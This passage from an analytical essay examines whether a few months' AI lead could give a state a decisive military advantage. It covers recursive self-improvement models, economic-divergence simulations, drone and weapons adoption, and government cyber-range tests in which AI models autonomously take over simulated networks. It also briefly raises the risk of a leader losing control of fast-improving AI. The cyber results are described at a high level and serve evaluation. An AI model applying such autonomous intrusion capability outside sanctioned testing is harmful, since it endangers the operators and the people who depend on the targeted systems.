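The leader's advantage depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time, so faster progress has the same effect as a longer lag. With a 12-month doubling time, the three-year lag in Amodei's comparison gives an eightfold advantage. A seven-month lag gives the same advantage if progress becomes about five times as fast, and a four-month lag does if progress becomes nine times as fast.

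The formula assumes that the follower goes through the same acceleration at the same speed. A follower with fewer chips might go through it more slowly, so its lag in months would also grow. The lag might shrink if the follower could steal or distil the leader's models.

A short burst of progress would widen the gap only briefly. Suppose capability doubles every two months for a year and then every 12 months again. A follower seven months behind would trail by a factor of 11 at the end of that year, but seven months later it would trail by a factor of only 1.5. The leader would have to use its advantage within those seven months, which may be too little time to build many weapons.

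### When progress speeds itself up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by nine economists and AI researchers, works out when the loop would make AI progress accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. The paper calls this "self-sustaining acceleration". Its main variable is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given capability.

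Let *E* be the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when *A* rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*A*^(*E* − 1),

so growth accelerates only if *E* is greater than 1. In their basic model of AI research,

*E* = *a* + *b* × *c*.

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, *b* is the effect of more capable AI on that search, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. For AI, *b* × *c* has to make up the difference.

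If *E* is 1.2, every doubling of *A* makes growth about 15 per cent faster. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within eight years, which is the strict mathematical meaning of an intelligence explosion. If *E* is 0.8, every doubling makes growth about 13 per cent slower, and progress fades even though AI contributes to it. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because even if machines did all the research, ideas could become harder to find faster than the machines improved.

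### What could stop the loop

Even if *E* starts above 1, several shortages could later push it below 1, including limited capacity to run experiments. Suppose researchers spend half of a project's time thinking and coding, and the other half waiting for test runs to finish. Infinitely fast AI researchers would then only double the project's speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can replace extra experiments have been inconclusive.

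AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If two necessary calculations each use half the computing power, cutting one's use to zero only halves the total. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. Code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low branches. Such an agent would produce a burst of progress and then need people again.

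Many algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithmic progress made initial training 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. A developer with excellent algorithms could therefore still have to wait for chips. The need for chips would slow the leader but could hurt China more. China has perhaps a fifth as much computing power as the United States, so it would gain less from the same algorithms even if it stole all of them.

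Shortages of good training data could also slow AI progress, particularly in work where a computer can't easily check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in programming, mathematics and similar fields than across the whole economy. A state might then have a large lead in software but only a slight one in making drones.

### What AI companies have measured

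Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before early 2025, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024.

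Lines of code are a poor measure of research. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and technical workers in a METR survey put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. People often misjudge their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and cite an influential 2025 study in which AI made programmers slower.

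A better test is whether AI makes good research decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers, and its Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. The latest models also generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they still do badly on complex debugging.

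OpenAI has published figures mainly on how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on these agents, which he reads as rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. A company wouldn't spend this much on agents it thought useless, but the chart doesn't show what the agents discovered.

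The effect on overall progress seems modest so far. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, hardly more than the earlier trend of 14 or 15, whereas a twofold acceleration would have produced about 30. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it could miss an acceleration that began inside a company in the past few months.

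### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available measurements into a rough test. They rearranged their condition so that three quantities, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

- The return to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- The capability gained from better algorithms. Each time effective computing power rises by a factor of about 2.7, a model gains 6.5 points on Epoch's index.
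- The proportional rise in research effort for each extra index point. This is the number nobody knows.

The product exceeds 1 if one extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To estimate the actual figure, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it grew by about 9 per cent a point. To grow by 15 per cent a point, it would have had to rise roughly ninefold.

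On these numbers, each point of progress leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. The extra progress is considerable but dies away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar boundary using a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. Progress amplifies itself when the number is above 1, and the effect fades when it is below 1.

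The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. If productivity only doubled, which is the upper end of METR's survey, the figure would be about 4 per cent. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Their method treats an input's share of spending as its share of influence, so quadrupling researchers' output would raise total research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 per cent a point.

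But an average can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain over those last four would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold increase makes something like this conceivable, though heavy use isn't necessarily productive. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In their note for METR, two of them add that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

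In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029. People with a record of accurate forecasting gave 8 per cent. At three times today's speed, a seven-month lag would equal 21 months of progress at today's pace. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because AI research done without humans might not be much faster.

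### The economic route

A lead might also widen because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips to produce or run more AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models this process with two rival economies. A short essay of the same name explains why such an economic model is useful. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, seemed to match the best American AI models at a fraction of the cost, but countries with similar AI models may still differ greatly in how much their economies gain from them.

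Sytsma follows the gaps between the leader and the follower in technology, in deployment (how much AI labour the economy uses) and in hardware. He measures the gaps in logarithms, so a technology gap of 0.5 means that the leader is about 65 per cent ahead. Without the initial head start and any shortage of hardware, the core of the model is:

yearly change in technology gap = *p* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

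yearly change in deployment gap = *ρ* × technology gap + *q* × deployment gap

The rate *p* measures how fast a technological lead grows or shrinks by itself. If *p* is −0.14, the gap halves about every five years as the follower copies the leader. If *p* is positive, a lead in technology produces a larger one, as in an intelligence explosion. The number *q* is always negative because the follower eventually adopts AI too. Using AI teaches the leader how to improve it (*β*), and better AI is easier to deploy (*ρ*).

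Hardware completes the loop from technology to deployment to reinvestment. When the leader doesn't have enough chips and data centres, deployment can't keep growing, but its extra income pays for more of them. Sytsma found two pathways to lasting dominance:

- Self-improving technology. A positive *p* can widen the gap without any help from the economy.
- Accumulation. Even if *p* is negative, the gap grows when *β* × *ρ* is greater than *p* × *q*. With *p* and *q* both at −0.2, for example, values of 0.3 for *β* and *ρ* are enough, since 0.09 is greater than 0.04. If hardware is scarce, reinvested income can have a similar effect.

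Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 Monte Carlo simulations, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, investment responded either quickly or slowly, and each run covered 20 years.

In about 21 per cent of the runs, the economies were on course to converge. In another 28 per cent they were diverging, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher. In the remaining 51 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. If it invested a tenth of its income in hardware, it would spend at least as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

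A longer head start made little difference to whether the economies diverged, but made an extreme gap more likely. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *p* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so a technological lead was self-reinforcing by assumption in about five-eighths of the runs. This group included 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap. By these proportions, nearly four-fifths of the runs with a self-reinforcing lead reached such a gap, while accumulation alone produced one in only about one in 18 of the other runs.

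The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lead after the follower has copied what it can. No measurement supports the last figure, and leaks like those that have kept China close would reduce it. He also assumed that only the leader automates its research, but a rival seven months behind would presumably automate its own about seven months later. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster the further behind it was, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

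He also tested what happened if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength package of measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 per cent of runs without self-improving technology, but only 6 per cent of runs with it.

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that its owners can control it. He says that economic dominance doesn't mean a state can coerce others by force. Even with self-improving technology, the leader in his model took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich, which would give a nuclear-armed rival plenty of time to respond.

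### AI just behind the leader

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise an objection that applies to both routes. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but that doesn't mean level *N* gives a decisive advantage over a close rival at level *N* − 1. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15.

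This is a good objection to the common argument that the first state to build AGI or superintelligence wins because the technology is so powerful. The leader's AI should be compared with the AI its rival would have at that time. Amodei's analogy with swordsmen leaves this out, because the swordsmen have had no chance to copy the Marines' rifles.

Whether the objection holds depends partly on how fast capability doubles. Suppose, for illustration, that a level is one doubling of capability. A follower seven months behind is then just over half a level back if capability doubles every 12 months, and three and a half levels back if it doubles every two months. It would be 15 levels back only if capability doubled every two weeks.

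The objection is therefore convincing at roughly the present pace of progress, but if progress becomes fast enough, a rival that is close in time may be far behind in capability. A defender of the strong claim can accept that no single level is decisive and still argue that the follower will be many levels behind. Nobody knows how many levels ahead a state must be to have a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use 30 and 15 only as an example.

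The first of two replies to the argument from an intelligence explosion is that the follower can steal the leader's model. Theft would briefly bring the follower level, but rapid progress would soon make the stolen model out of date. With a two-month doubling time, a thief who couldn't improve the model would be behind by a factor of 4 after four months. Repeated theft would work better.

Their other reply is that very fast progress makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a state that can't control its AI gains no advantage from it. This risk grows with the speed of progress, so the conditions that would best overcome the objection about adjacent levels also endanger the leader. But the leader might keep control, and a government that feared defeat might accept the risk.

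### Signs that a lead is widening

A widening lead would show up first in the gap between the two countries' scores. At 15 index points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 9 points. If the gap grew to 18 points while the lag stayed at seven months, the pace of progress would have doubled. A gap of about 41 points would equal a lag of roughly three years at today's pace. If Chinese models sped up by the same amount some months after American ones, that would suggest both countries' research loops were working. If they didn't, the lag would start to grow.

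Fast progress would not prove that AI was driving it, since companies are also buying far more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also warns that AI research could become self-amplifying before any acceleration was visible. The paper recommends watching how strong the feedback is, how well improvements carry over to the next model, how long each development cycle takes and how quickly further progress becomes harder.

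Much of this information exists only inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said extra researchers would achieve little without more computing power, the same would probably be true of a sudden supply of AI researchers.

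Governments may not want such figures published. A state that kept its best model secret to prevent distillation would also stop rivals from seeing how far behind they were, and those rivals might overestimate the gap as easily as underestimate it.

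## From better AI models to weapons in the field

An AI lead can affect a war only once it has produced something soldiers can use. That can take weeks for new software that runs on computers they already have, or well over a decade for a new combat aircraft.

### One drone, from idea to unit

Steckler (2026), a former army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* to explain what slows the American armed forces' adoption of AI. One example of an autonomous drone is a cheap attack drone that can find its own target when the enemy jams its radio.

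Most of the research on such a drone is on software. The drone has to recognise a tank, tell a working one from a wreck, and find its way without satellite navigation. AI agents could write and test this software much faster than people can. But Steckler reports that the best object-detection programs do about 30 per cent worse on the small computers a drone can carry than in the laboratory. Good training data are also scarce. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and nobody has anything like that for an enemy's rear areas. Better AI could shrink a large program to fit a small computer and generate realistic training images, so neither limit is permanent. However, the enemy also changes what the drone sees. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and disguising themselves as trees.

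AI could cut design time from years to weeks, but engineers have sometimes designed weapons very quickly without it. In 1940 North American Aviation designed and built the first P-51 Mustang fighter in about 100 days. The aircraft took another 20 months to reach combat.

Simulation can replace some testing, but a simulator reproduces only what its makers know about. In a 2020 simulator contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. It took three more years for AI to fly a real aircraft in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 test flights. Steckler warns against cutting tests too far, because soldiers won't use a system they don't trust.

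AI could help produce drones by simplifying their design, planning the assembly line and spotting defects. But somebody still has to build the factory and supply it with motors, batteries, chips and explosives. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. An American company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Small drones are easier to make than robots, and Ukrainian manufacturers began in workshops.

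Soldiers then have to learn to use the drone, and commanders have to decide what it is for. AI could tutor the soldiers and play the enemy in thousands of war games, but it could do less to build trust between soldiers and machines. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) notes that soldiers in the best small units can recognise each other's walk in the dark, and it doubts that machines will fit smoothly into such groups. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, want doctrine to state where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decision. Armies find such changes hard. The US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. It first paired helicopters with drones in Iraq in 2006, and Steckler describes the two decades since as stagnation.

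If stage *i* normally takes *t*ᵢ years and AI makes it *s*ᵢ times as fast, the whole project takes

*t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*s*ₙ

years. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon takes ten years, of which research and design take three. If AI makes those two stages 100 times as fast and changes nothing else, the weapon still takes seven years. If AI also doubles the speed of everything else, it takes three and a half.

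### Decades of research in a few years

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a century of military technology in less than a decade therefore depends on more than quick invention. His supporters have some good arguments. Millions of AI researchers could work on hundreds of weapons at once, so a state would get several decades of advances together even if each weapon still took years. These researchers could also choose better experiments, so that they needed fewer, and design weapons around parts that factories already make.

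Governments have sped up weapons development before. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, but roughly nine-tenths of its money went to building plants and making nuclear material. An AI that worked out the physics immediately would have saved little of that money.

Robots could in principle build the plants too. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. The last phase is highly speculative. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. That is plausible, because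 a second factory usually doubles output, while researchers often duplicate each other's work.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, infers from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Today a shortage of workers limits growth. If robots did all the work, the number of machines would limit growth instead, and machines can make more machines. For example, if factories and robots worth $100 million produced another $100 million worth in a year, after replacing whatever wore out, industry would double every year.

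A commentator who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The world would also have to reach full automation first. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories worldwide made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They think factories could be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful enough for demand to soar at the end of 2027. The main obstacle is a shortage of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. American manufacturing employs nearly 13 million people, so robots would probably not match even that workforce before the early 2030s.

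Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. Superintelligent managers might do much better than human ones. For comparison, when the government directed American industry in the Second World War, production of fighter aircraft grew 2.8-fold a year, and synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry.

Supplies of materials and energy could take longer to expand than factories. A new mine often takes over ten years to open, and buyers of large gas turbines for power stations already wait several years. For industry to double every year, its supply of metal and electricity must keep up, unless AI finds ways to use much less of both.

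AI therefore seems most likely to shorten the development of weapons whose parts already exist in large numbers, such as small drones. A new submarine or missile shield would take far longer. A seven-month lead is also much shorter than the time it takes to build a factory in the West.

### Buying the weapon

The American government has struggled to field even simple drones. Paul Scharre, executive director of the Washington think tank CNAS, reports in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the Pentagon's Replicator programme of 2023 aimed to deploy thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The Pentagon has since committed over $1 billion to buy 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College publication, argues that American purchasing can't keep up with how quickly China and Russia adapt.

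Political disputes can also limit military use of AI. The Cipher Brief reports that Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A country's AI lead belongs partly to companies, so its armed forces may not be able to use all of it.

Steckler expects a total war with a rival such as China to lower most of the barriers he describes. When roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq, the defence secretary made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, and the armed forces fielded 10,000 of them in about 18 months. But Steckler doesn't expect a war to supply missing components or make thousands of new systems work together, and he fears that the United States would then be starting too late.

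### Weeks or years

Anthropic and The Cipher Brief disagree about how quickly armed forces can make use of a better AI model, and each is right about some capabilities. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that when a new model becomes highly capable at autonomous targeting, swarm coordination or finding software flaws, the state that controls it can field the capability "in weeks, not years". The Cipher Brief replies, in effect, that armed forces need years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months has almost no military value.

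Anthropic's claim fits the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the American armed forces. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Steckler cites an official who says that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Replacing a model in Maven with a better one could well take only weeks. But the Pentagon began the project in 2017, and such a quick upgrade depends on years of work connecting databases and training analysts.

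Software that has to run on a drone is harder to update. According to The Cipher Brief, most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy will try to cut, and OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides its models only through the cloud. Swarms also need many drones, radios that resist jamming and officers who know what orders to give. Anthropic says the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but doesn't say how well this works. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company, called the state of swarming "overstated". Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a shift to swarming warfare would probably come over the next several decades.

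The times in this table are rough judgements based on these cases.

| Capability | Time from new model to use | What must already exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing intelligence and listing targets | Weeks | Connected databases and trained staff |
| Finding flaws in software | Weeks | Skilled operators and computing power |
| Better target recognition on drones | Weeks to months | Drones with suitable chips |
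| Large, coordinated swarms | Years | Mass production, secure radios and new doctrine |
| New combat aircraft or warships | Often over ten years | Factories, test ranges and crews |

A seven-month lead could matter in a war already under way, because the leader could upgrade its software several times before the other side caught up. A three-year lead would be long enough to develop several generations of small drones and build a new factory, but not to build a new fleet.

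### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), published by RAND in January 2026, is the most systematic study of what AI would do to the fighting itself. It divides warfare into four competitions and uses history and simple models to assess how AI might change each one. It describes its assessment as preliminary.

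**Quantity against quality.** The study expects AI to help quantity. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains that the authors used Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. A force's strength in this model is

*q* × *N*²,

where *N* is the number of aircraft and *q* is how effective each one is. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. Three hundred jets that are each nine times as effective as a drone have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. Nine hundred and fifty drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, and win.

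The ninefold figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51. The paper treats this as probably near the most that one side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. It also estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 would. A side with three of these robots for every J-20 would spend about 64 per cent as much as its opponent. To be worth its price, a crewed jet would have to be about 22 times (4.7²) as effective as the robot.

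The square law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight and shoot at any enemy. Cheap drones may lack the range to reach the fight, or may arrive a few at a time. If the battle turns into a series of duels, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and a ninefold advantage in quality would beat 4.7 times as many drones. An AI lead of several years might also produce a quality advantage well above ninefold, and the leader could build cheap drones too.

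**Hiding against finding.** AI can combine data from satellites, radar and radio intercepts to find forces faster. The study predicts that hiders will keep up if they invest in deception. AI could control decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead, a combination the study calls "fog of war machines". The study's stronger argument is that even superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. It also notes that no known method of combining data from many sensors is always fast, but this helps hiders less than it seems to, since a finder often needs only a good guess.

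War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) suggested that AI might help forces hide at least as much as it helps them find the enemy. It cites Admiral Bill Owens's prediction, made around 2000, that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone", which they still can't do. The competition between hiding and finding also determines whether submarines and mobile missiles can survive.

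**Centralised against decentralised command.** The study favours mission command, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, over having an AI at headquarters direct everything or letting swarms make their own decisions. Many armies already try to work this way. AI would make both headquarters and forward units cleverer, but each would still know things the other did not.

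Cyber attackers have an advantage today because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. The study predicts that AI will help defenders in the long term by writing code with fewer flaws, though the defenders' own AI would give attackers another target.

Mass, deception and delegated command also work against an enemy with good AI. In a summary reproduced by Homeland Security News Wire, RAND advises the United States not to count on an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage" and to plan for sophisticated opponents who adapt. That is sensible advice, but it means the study offers little evidence about a war against an opponent three years behind, which is the case Amodei describes.

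### What AI has added in Ukraine

Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, and Scharre writes that drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties. Humans still pilot nearly all of them. AI's most useful contribution so far is terminal guidance, which takes over when jamming cuts the radio link and steers the drone to the target its pilot has already chosen.

The best measure of its effect comes from a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, which Steckler cites. It found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. If the drone itself costs $500 and the module raises the share that reach their targets from 15 to 75 per cent, the cost of getting one drone to its target falls from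 about $3,300 to about $1,100. Reaching a target doesn't mean destroying it, and Steckler adds that the strikes are still not very precise.

A threefold saving is a large military benefit, but it is much smaller than the advantage Marines would have over swordsmen. Many drones in Ukraine now use a low-tech alternative to AI guidance, a fibre-optic cable to the pilot that an enemy can't jam. Both armies use cables and AI guidance, and neither has gained a lasting advantage from them. With drones constantly overhead, both sides find it hard to gather enough troops for a large attack.

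Justin Bronk, a British specialist in air power, argued in Foreign Affairs that cheap drones do so well in Ukraine because neither side controls the air and both lost many of their best armoured units early in the war. A war over Taiwan would be different, since most small quadcopters couldn't cross the strait.

### The war with Iran

The United States controlled the air over Iran in the war that began on 28 February 2026 and stopped on 8 April. Steckler reports that it struck over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If staff using Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, they could pick targets about 15 times as fast as the armed forces could hit them. Better AI would then have added little without more aircraft and bombs.

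Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe mistakenly that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases.

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and seven American service members died. Scharre estimates that an Iranian Shahed drone costs $35,000, or perhaps as little as $7,000, and that a Patriot interceptor costs $4 million. The United States used up about half its Patriots. It has cheaper interceptors, including the Merops at about $15,000, but not enough of them. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in power and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

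Scharre concludes that drones and AI are narrowing American military superiority. Cheap drones use commercial parts that almost anyone can buy. Chinese AI models are only months behind, and AI spreads faster than armed forces can adopt it, so the advantage goes to whoever adopts it best. He also cites Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. So gaps about as long as the one in Amodei's comparison have been fairly common, though AI may change more in three years than tanks did.

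He goes too far when he writes that the United States no longer has a "discernible advantage" in emerging technologies. It still has about five times as much AI computing power as China. He himself recommends export controls to limit China's computing power, and suggests that restricting the release of the best American models, which makes them harder to distil, could help stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. In the war with Iran, American forces dominated the sky and lost few people, so their superiority in battle was still very large. But they failed to stop the launches or achieve their political aims, which better weapons have often failed to do.

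### China's advantage in drones and factories

China makes the technology that most small drones depend on. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for hobby drones, from which small military drones developed. American substitutes cost far more and often still contain Chinese parts. Steckler says that the alternatives needed to mass-produce drones without those parts don't yet exist, so a war with China would cut off supplies when the United States needed them most. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that because the United States is weak in drones, robots and batteries, its weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are meant to fight.

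Scharre points out that the US Army is buying only 50,000 drones a year, although America's economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's. China could probably outproduce both countries. China's Unitree already makes about 40 per cent of the world's four-legged robots, and Chinese manufacturers' prices are over 90 per cent lower than those of the American pioneer Boston Dynamics. Somewhat worse AI would not necessarily cancel this production advantage. By the square law, a drone force twice as large wins unless each of the enemy's drones is at least four times as effective.

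Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. Binder's doubling time of one year for robot-run industry gives a rough answer. China's manufacturing output is worth between one and a half and two times America's. At that growth rate, a seven-month head start would multiply American output by 1.5 before China begins, which would at best bring the two countries level. A three-year head start would multiply American output by eight and leave China far behind, if American factories could expand that fast without Chinese components.

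## Cyber attack and cyber defence

A state with better AI could probably use it in cyber operations sooner than in other kinds of warfare, because hacking needs no mines, factories or test flights. A model that can find flaws in software can do much of the work of hacking, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computing power supports. Human specialists are much scarcer. The Cyber Mission Force, which carries out most of the American armed forces' cyber operations, has about 6,000 people, and recruiting and training them took years.

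An attacker has to get into a network, reach the machines that matter and do something there that hurts the other side. AI has become very good at moving through networks in recent tests, but these tests give much less evidence about whether it could seriously harm a country.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

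On 1 December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately build in an attack route. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
| --- | --- | --- |
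| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out only months before GPT-6 Astra, so a lead as short as the present American one could make the difference between always failing and always succeeding on a particular network.

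The attacks were also cheap. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For the price of one $4 million Patriot interceptor, a state could buy nearly 24,000 such runs, and with enough chips it could carry them all out at once.

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of cyber task the model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 AISI had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

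Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a state seven months ahead of a rival with that model would have a model with a horizon of about 45 minutes, and a state three years ahead would have one with a horizon of about 54 hours. The 54-hour figure is very uncertain, because AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell how much longer a task it could complete.

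OpenAI has its own scale. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber security. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions without a human guiding it:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, known as zero-days, in many well-protected critical systems.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

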